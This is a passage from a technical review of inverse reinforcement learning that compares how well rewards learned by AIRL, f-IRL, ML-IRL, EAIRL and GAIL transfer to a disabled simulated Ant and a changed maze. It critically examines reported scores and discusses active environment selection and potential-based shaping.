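Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while the friction or the weight of an object can be easy to change. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. They assume finitely many states and actions, recorded actions, a known temperature and a reward that is linear in known features. They measure transfer by the *worst-case suboptimality*, which is the largest loss in true value, including entropy, across the available environments when the learner optimises its estimated reward in each one.

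The method measures how much the expert's policy in an environment would change if a reward parameter changed slightly. The more the policy would change, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to estimate that parameter. If the policy would not change at all, as with shaping terms and rewards at unreachable states, no number of demonstrations helps.

The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. After that, it repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parameters it knows least. Villin and colleagues prove that once this warm-up is complete, the loss after n rounds of m demonstrations is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

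$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}$$

Here d_U is the number of independent directions in which the available environments reveal the reward, and d_⋆ is a related quantity that also depends on how much the demonstrations vary. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The warm-up can be very long if the expert almost never takes some options, as at low temperatures.

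For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term for reward directions that matter there but can't be learned from any of the available environments. This term generalizes the c in the chessboard example. More demonstrations do not reduce it, and only a more varied set of environments can remove it.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, grouped in sets of ten. They used two kinds of set, one where the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts and one where the differences were uneven. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows this loss averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

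| Method | Evenly different sets | Unevenly different sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learned reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One environment, GAIL's signal as the reward | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments differed from one another by similar amounts, most of the gain came from seeing several of them, and choosing them actively added little. The choice mattered much more when the differences were uneven. Active choice did best without the warm-up that the proof requires, so the theory is more conservative than necessary.

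The reward learned from a single environment did worse than behaviour cloning, which reuses the old policy. This result goes against the usual argument for learning a reward. But these rewards could depend on the action, which leaves the most room for shaping, so the experiment does not show how a state-only reward would have done. The GAIL result adds some evidence for the theoretical claim that a discriminator's output makes a poor reward after training.

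In a second test, the learner could watch the expert in 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. Choosing mazes actively, without a warm-up, achieved the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

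## What happened when learned rewards were used under changed dynamics

Two simulated tasks designed by Fu and colleagues in 2017 became the usual test of reward transfer. In the first, an expert ant with four working legs runs forward, and the learner infers a reward from those runs. The learner then freezes that reward and uses it to train a new policy for an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. The score is the new policy's return under the true reward, which is not available to the learner.

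*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reuses the task and explains how the joints are disabled. The gear ratio, which converts each command into torque at a joint, is 150 at the working joints and 1 at the disabled ones, so the same command produces 1/150 as much torque at a disabled joint. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant has to turn to face the direction of travel and then crawl with its hind legs.

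In the second task, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, the only way past a wall is on the left. In the test, the wall has moved, so the only way past is on the right.

Fu and colleagues trained all their policies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an *on-policy* method, which learns only from runs of the current policy. They averaged five runs of each method. On the disabled Ant, AIRL's state-only reward produced a return of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. With AIRL's state-action reward, the ant did not move forward at all. In the maze, only AIRL's state-only reward led the point to the goal consistently. The state-action rewards drew it along the old route, which the wall now blocked. The rewired buttons in the previous section caused the same failure.

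A state-only reward doesn't help if the method used to learn it can't learn the original task. GAN-GCL, an adversarial version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories, scored −43.4 on the disabled Ant with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward. It had already done poorly on the healthy Ant, scoring 461 compared with the expert's 1,538.

GAIL produces only a policy, so Fu and colleagues ran that policy unchanged in the new environments. It scored −58.8 on the disabled Ant and −29.9 in the maze. The other methods had the advantage of training a new policy in each new environment, which a learned reward makes possible. Villin and colleagues found that copying the old policy worked better than retraining with learned rewards, but the rewards in their test could depend on the action.

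Fu and colleagues also tested transfer in their random 16-state environments by replacing all the transition probabilities. The state-only reward did as well as the true one, and the state-action reward did only slightly better than random behaviour. Transfer on the Ant reached only 41% of the true-reward score, probably because of something the small environments lack, such as torque costs, unfamiliar states or a hard training problem.

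### f-IRL on the disabled Ant

Ni and colleagues ran f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL on the disabled Ant but not in the maze. Their main comparison combines results from two papers:

| What controlled or trained the disabled Ant | Return | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | Fu and colleagues, apparently from the wrong task |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| MaxEnt IRL's reward | 145.5 | Ni and colleagues |
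| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 | Ni and colleagues |
| True reward | 315.5 | the same value as in Fu and colleagues |

Ni and colleagues state that they copied the GAIL and AIRL scores because their own AIRL run did not match the published result. For GAIL, they copied the maze score, not the Ant score. The correct Ant score is −58.8, so the error makes GAIL look better than it was and doesn't weaken the case for learning a reward.

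The mixture of sources matters more for AIRL. Fu and colleagues trained with TRPO, while Ni and colleagues trained with SAC, so f-IRL's 11-point lead over AIRL could come from the difference in policy learners. The ceiling of 315.5 is also uncertain. Arnob trained SAC on the disabled Ant's true reward and reports an average of 1,089 over ten seeds, while Zeng and colleagues, who also used SAC, got 320. A gap this large suggests that the set-ups differ in some other way, perhaps in run length, so raw scores from different papers are not comparable.

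f-IRL reached 45% of the true-reward score of 315.5, and MaxEnt IRL reached 46%. Measured from GAIL's score of −58.8 instead of zero, the figures are 53% and 55%. About half of the possible return was missing, so the reward transferred only in part. The ant did learn to crawl forward, using its disabled legs as supports, and Ni and colleagues call the transfer successful.

The result shows no advantage over MaxEnt IRL, which scored 4.4 points higher. Ni and colleagues report no measure of spread for either method, but in a later rerun of AIRL on the same task, the standard deviation between seeds was 27 points. With that spread and three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference would be 22 points, so a gap of 4.4 could easily be due to chance. The theory also predicts similar scores for these two methods.

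One appendix gives the number of expert trajectories in this experiment as 16, and another gives it as 32. Neither the table nor the appendices identify which divergence f-IRL used, so the test can't help in choosing between forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon.

Ni and colleagues' appendix also reports a higher score for f-IRL, 232.5, which others often quote. This is the score of the best seed with up to 50 expert trajectories. The other values in that table are the same as before, so MaxEnt IRL was neither given the extra trajectories nor scored on its best seed. The comparison therefore cannot support Ni and colleagues' conclusion that f-IRL beats the baselines by a large margin when it has more demonstrations.

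Choosing the best seed could account for the whole increase. If three seeds have a mean of 141 and a standard deviation of 108, the best of them will score about 232 on average, even if the extra demonstrations don't help. A standard deviation of 108 would be large, but f-IRL's on the healthy Ant was more than 60% of its mean in one case. The extra demonstrations may also have helped, but checking this would require averages over all seeds for both methods.

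### Transferring the recording or the reward

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested f-IRL on the disabled Ant again, alongside their own method, ML-IRL, and distinguished two kinds of transfer. In *reward transfer*, the test described above, the learner infers a reward on the healthy Ant, freezes that reward and uses it to train a new policy on the disabled Ant. In *data transfer*, the learner infers the reward entirely on the disabled Ant, using the healthy Ant's recording.

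Data transfer doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change, because the learner uses the reward only under the new dynamics. It also requires the laboratory to keep the recording and repeat all of inverse reinforcement learning for each new body, whereas reward transfer requires only the reward and an ordinary reinforcement learner.

Every method had a single expert trajectory:

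| | Data transfer | Reward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −11.78 | −1.04 |
| AIRL | −5.39 | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 188.85 | 156.45 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 221.51 | 187.69 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

IQ-Learn learns soft Q values directly, then derives a reward from them. Zeng and colleagues attribute its failure to those values, which depend on the old dynamics and may be inaccurate.

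AIRL's reward-transfer score of 130.3 is identical to the one in Fu and colleagues' paper, so it was almost certainly copied from there. The figure appears in three papers but represents only one set of five runs. AIRL's data-transfer score must come from a new run, because Fu and colleagues had no such test. The table therefore can't show that AIRL is better at reward transfer than at data transfer.

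Even with one trajectory instead of 16 or 32, f-IRL reached 49% of the true-reward score, close to its 45% in 2020. This is a reason to doubt that a shortage of demonstrations limited f-IRL. ML-IRL reached 59%, and its score was 31 points higher than f-IRL's. That difference would be about two standard errors if scores varied across seeds as much as in the AIRL rerun and each method had six seeds, as in Zeng and colleagues' other tests. This evidence is suggestive at most, but f-IRL did not transfer better than a maximum-likelihood method in either paper.

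Both f-IRL and ML-IRL scored higher with data transfer. An example shows one way this can happen. At α = 1, an expert presses either button a to enter room A, worth 1, or button b to enter room B, worth 0. It enters A 73% of the time. The learner's button a is faulty and leads to B half the time.

With reward transfer, if the learner has recovered the true reward, button a is worth only 0.5 to it. It presses button a 62% of the time and enters A 31% of the time, which is the soft-optimal behaviour for the true reward. With data transfer, the learner tries to enter A 73% of the time but can do so at most 50% of the time. Each update raises the reward for A, until the learner presses button a nearly every time and enters A in almost half its runs.

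Data transfer therefore earns more of the true reward in this example, even though it learns the wrong reward. The exaggerated value of A makes up for the faulty button, and the agent acts less randomly than the true objective would favour. Something similar may happen on the disabled Ant, where the return counts only the true reward, not the entropy bonus.

Another possible reason is that in data transfer, learning includes the disabled ant's own states, whereas in reward transfer the reward network has to generalise to crawling postures that the healthy ant may never have shown. This can't be the whole problem, though, because even with data transfer f-IRL reached only 59% of the true-reward score, and ML-IRL 69%.

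The recording may cause part of the remaining shortfall. A healthy ant's forward speed always comes with a four-legged stride, so a short recording gives little information about which one matters. If both increase the learned reward, a disabled ant can earn some reward by holding its working legs in stride-like positions, even when this slows it down. The recovery theorem rules this out for a perfect match under suitable dynamics, but one trajectory is far from enough to guarantee such a match.

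### Rewards that include the action

The true reward for running includes a penalty for large torques, which a state-only reward can't express directly. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes state-only rewards unsuitable for most real robots. Their method, EAIRL, learns a reward that depends on the state and the action.

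EAIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator but replaces its free shaping function with *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action influences its next state. The policy also earns a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment. Qureshi and colleagues expect this bonus to keep the policy from fitting the demonstrations too closely, so that the learned reward is useful in more situations.

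They reran AIRL on both transfer tasks, with five runs per method. The first column below comes from their separate imitation test on a healthy Ant.

| | Healthy Ant, imitation | Disabled Ant, transfer | Maze with moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 935 ± 11 | 433 ± 14 | −4.98 ± 0.29 |
| AIRL, state-only | 271 ± 9 | 176 ± 27 | −8.07 ± 0.50 |
| AIRL, state-action | 646 ± 42 | 46 ± 14 | −19.28 ± 2.03 |
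| EAIRL, state-action | 641 ± 26 | 348 ± 43 | −7.01 ± 0.61 |

AIRL's state-action version imitated the expert much better than its state-only version on the healthy Ant, reaching 69% of the expert's return against 29%. On the disabled Ant the order reversed, and the state-action version reached only 11% of the true-reward score, against 41% for the state-only version. A good imitation score is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward will transfer. This result independently supports Fu and colleagues' main claim, and the state-only version's 41% matches the figure in their experiment.

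EAIRL reached 81% on the disabled Ant. It beat state-only AIRL by about 173 points, with a standard error of about 23, so the difference is not plausibly due to chance. A reward that includes the action can therefore transfer well in practice, although no theorem guarantees it. However, Qureshi and colleagues were testing their own method, and they could not compare it with f-IRL, which did not yet exist.

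Qureshi and colleagues blame the state-only version's shortfall on the missing torque penalty. They report that without it, the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The missing penalty plausibly explains the flips but not the whole pattern, because the state-action version of AIRL could represent the penalty and transferred far worse. EAIRL differs from that version mainly in its use of empowerment, so empowerment probably produced much of the improvement. Qureshi and colleagues did not test a state-only reward with the same empowerment bonus, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

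Even before the dynamics changed, state-only AIRL reached only 29% of the expert's return on the healthy Ant, so it may not have learned a good reward in the first place. f-IRL and ML-IRL imitated the expert far better with state-only rewards, reaching around 80% of its return on the standard Ant in tests by Ni and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues. But they reached only 45% to 59% on the disabled Ant, so better imitation improved transfer only modestly, if at all.

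### Why a learned reward can fail on reuse

Fu and colleagues warn that rewards from the end of training are hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. The reward tends to explain behaviour only around the current policy. Once that policy stops making a mistake, later updates can erase the low reward that discouraged it. A new agent that makes the same mistake then gets no useful correction. The problem is worse for an agent with a new body, because it makes different mistakes.

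Their remedy was to train the discriminator on agent runs from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. f-IRL uses only new runs from the current agent for each update. Adding old runs to its classifier's training data would make the classifier compare the expert with a mixture of past agents, so its output would no longer give the density ratio that Theorem 4.1 requires.

The form of the reward could also matter. Fu and colleagues made AIRL's reward a linear function of the state and used a neural network only for the shaping term. A linear reward for speed keeps increasing with speed for bodies and gaits outside the recording, while a neural network's output there can take almost any value. But Qureshi and colleagues used a two-layer network for the reward and found the same 41% for AIRL, so linearity was probably not decisive on this task.

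Arnob's results are less encouraging. He replaced AIRL's on-policy learner with SAC, which reuses stored steps from earlier policies, and trained the policy directly on a state-only reward. The method imitated the healthy Ant well, but a policy trained on the learned reward failed on the disabled Ant. In the maze, a policy trained on the learned reward reached the goal, but the results varied widely between seeds.

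SAC scored 1,089 with the true reward in Arnob's own experiments, so it can learn to move the disabled body. The failure must therefore involve the learned reward or the way he retrained the policy. Arnob started from the policy that had imitated the healthy ant rather than from a new policy, and he notes that such a policy explores little. In the maze, starting each run from a random point along the old policy's path improved the results and made them less variable, which suggests that poor exploration was part of the problem there.

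Arnob also suggests that the particular leg sizes may have favoured Fu and colleagues' method. This doesn't explain why one version of AIRL succeeded and another failed, because both used the same body. But it is a good reason to try other bodies, since a reward that works for one pair of disabled legs may not work for another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm used while learning the reward. Off-policy algorithms train on steps stored from earlier policies, but AIRL's discriminator uses the current policy's action probabilities, and this mismatch can make reward learning unstable. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another on-policy method, and then training the new agent with SAC, which needs fewer simulated steps. They report that this combination transfers much better.

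Their account fits the results of Fu and colleagues, who succeeded with TRPO, and Arnob, who failed on the Ant with SAC. SAC can still work for learning rewards, since f-IRL and ML-IRL both train their policies with it and scored above AIRL on the disabled Ant. Both methods avoid the mismatch because they use stored steps only to improve the policy and collect new runs of the current policy for each reward update. Zhang and colleagues also credit another off-policy method, OPIRL (Hoshino and colleagues, 2022), with generalising to unseen environments.

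Another approach, BC-IRL (Szot and colleagues, 2023), adjusts the reward so that the policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely, rather than trying to make reward high around the demonstrations. f-IRL similarly evaluates its reward by the state marginal of the resulting policy. Neither method tests the reward under other dynamics during training.

### Using a learned reward to guide exploration

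In the 6 × 6 room described earlier, Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a uniform target and added it as a potential to a new task's own reward. The dynamics stayed the same, so this did not test transfer to new dynamics. But it shows a way to reuse an imperfect reward with much less risk than making it the agent's only objective.

Let Φ be the learned reward and λ its weight. Over a run of T steps, the added terms have the discounted total

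$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\lambda\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\lambda\big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)\big)$$

The start term is the same for every policy. When a run is long, γ^T is close to zero, so the end term hardly matters and the best policy stays the same.

For example, suppose Φ is the distance from the starting corner, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Stepping out to distance 1 gives a reward of 0.99. Stepping back gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later, so the total reward for the round trip is zero.

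The guarantee is not exact for short runs. Ni and colleagues used runs of 30 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the factor γ^T is still 0.74. If the learner treats step 30 as the true end, the agent gets a bonus for finishing where Φ is high. A designer can remove this bonus by setting Φ to zero at the end of the run, or by having the learner treat the time limit as an interruption and keep estimating the value of the steps that would have followed. In this room, any leftover bonus would favour the far corner, where the goal was, so it might have made the guidance look more useful than it would be for other goals.

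The added terms help because the task's own reward gives almost no information at first. The goal region measures 0.05 by 0.05, or 1/14,400 of the floor. If each coordinate of a step is uniform between −1 and 1, 30 random steps typically carry the point only about 3 units along each axis. It has to cross the full 6 units along both axes to find the reward of 1, but along only one to find a reward of 0.1. This may be why SAC alone always ended up with a small reward, even though Ni and colleagues made the first 100 of its 270 training episodes completely random.

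With the learned potential, the agent earns reward immediately for each step away from the start, long before it has seen the goal. This is similar to giving the agent a rough initial estimate of each state's value. The estimate was useful here because the goal was far away. If the goal were close to the start, the same potential would at first draw the agent away from it and slow learning, although the best policy would not change.

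Shaping terms based on the actual next state cancel under any dynamics, so a designer who has even a sparse reward for a new task can add a learned reward as a potential without first proving that it transfers. A wrong learned reward may slow training or keep it from finding the best policy, but the objective remains correct. On the disabled Ant, however, the learned reward was the whole objective, so any error in it could change which behaviour was best.
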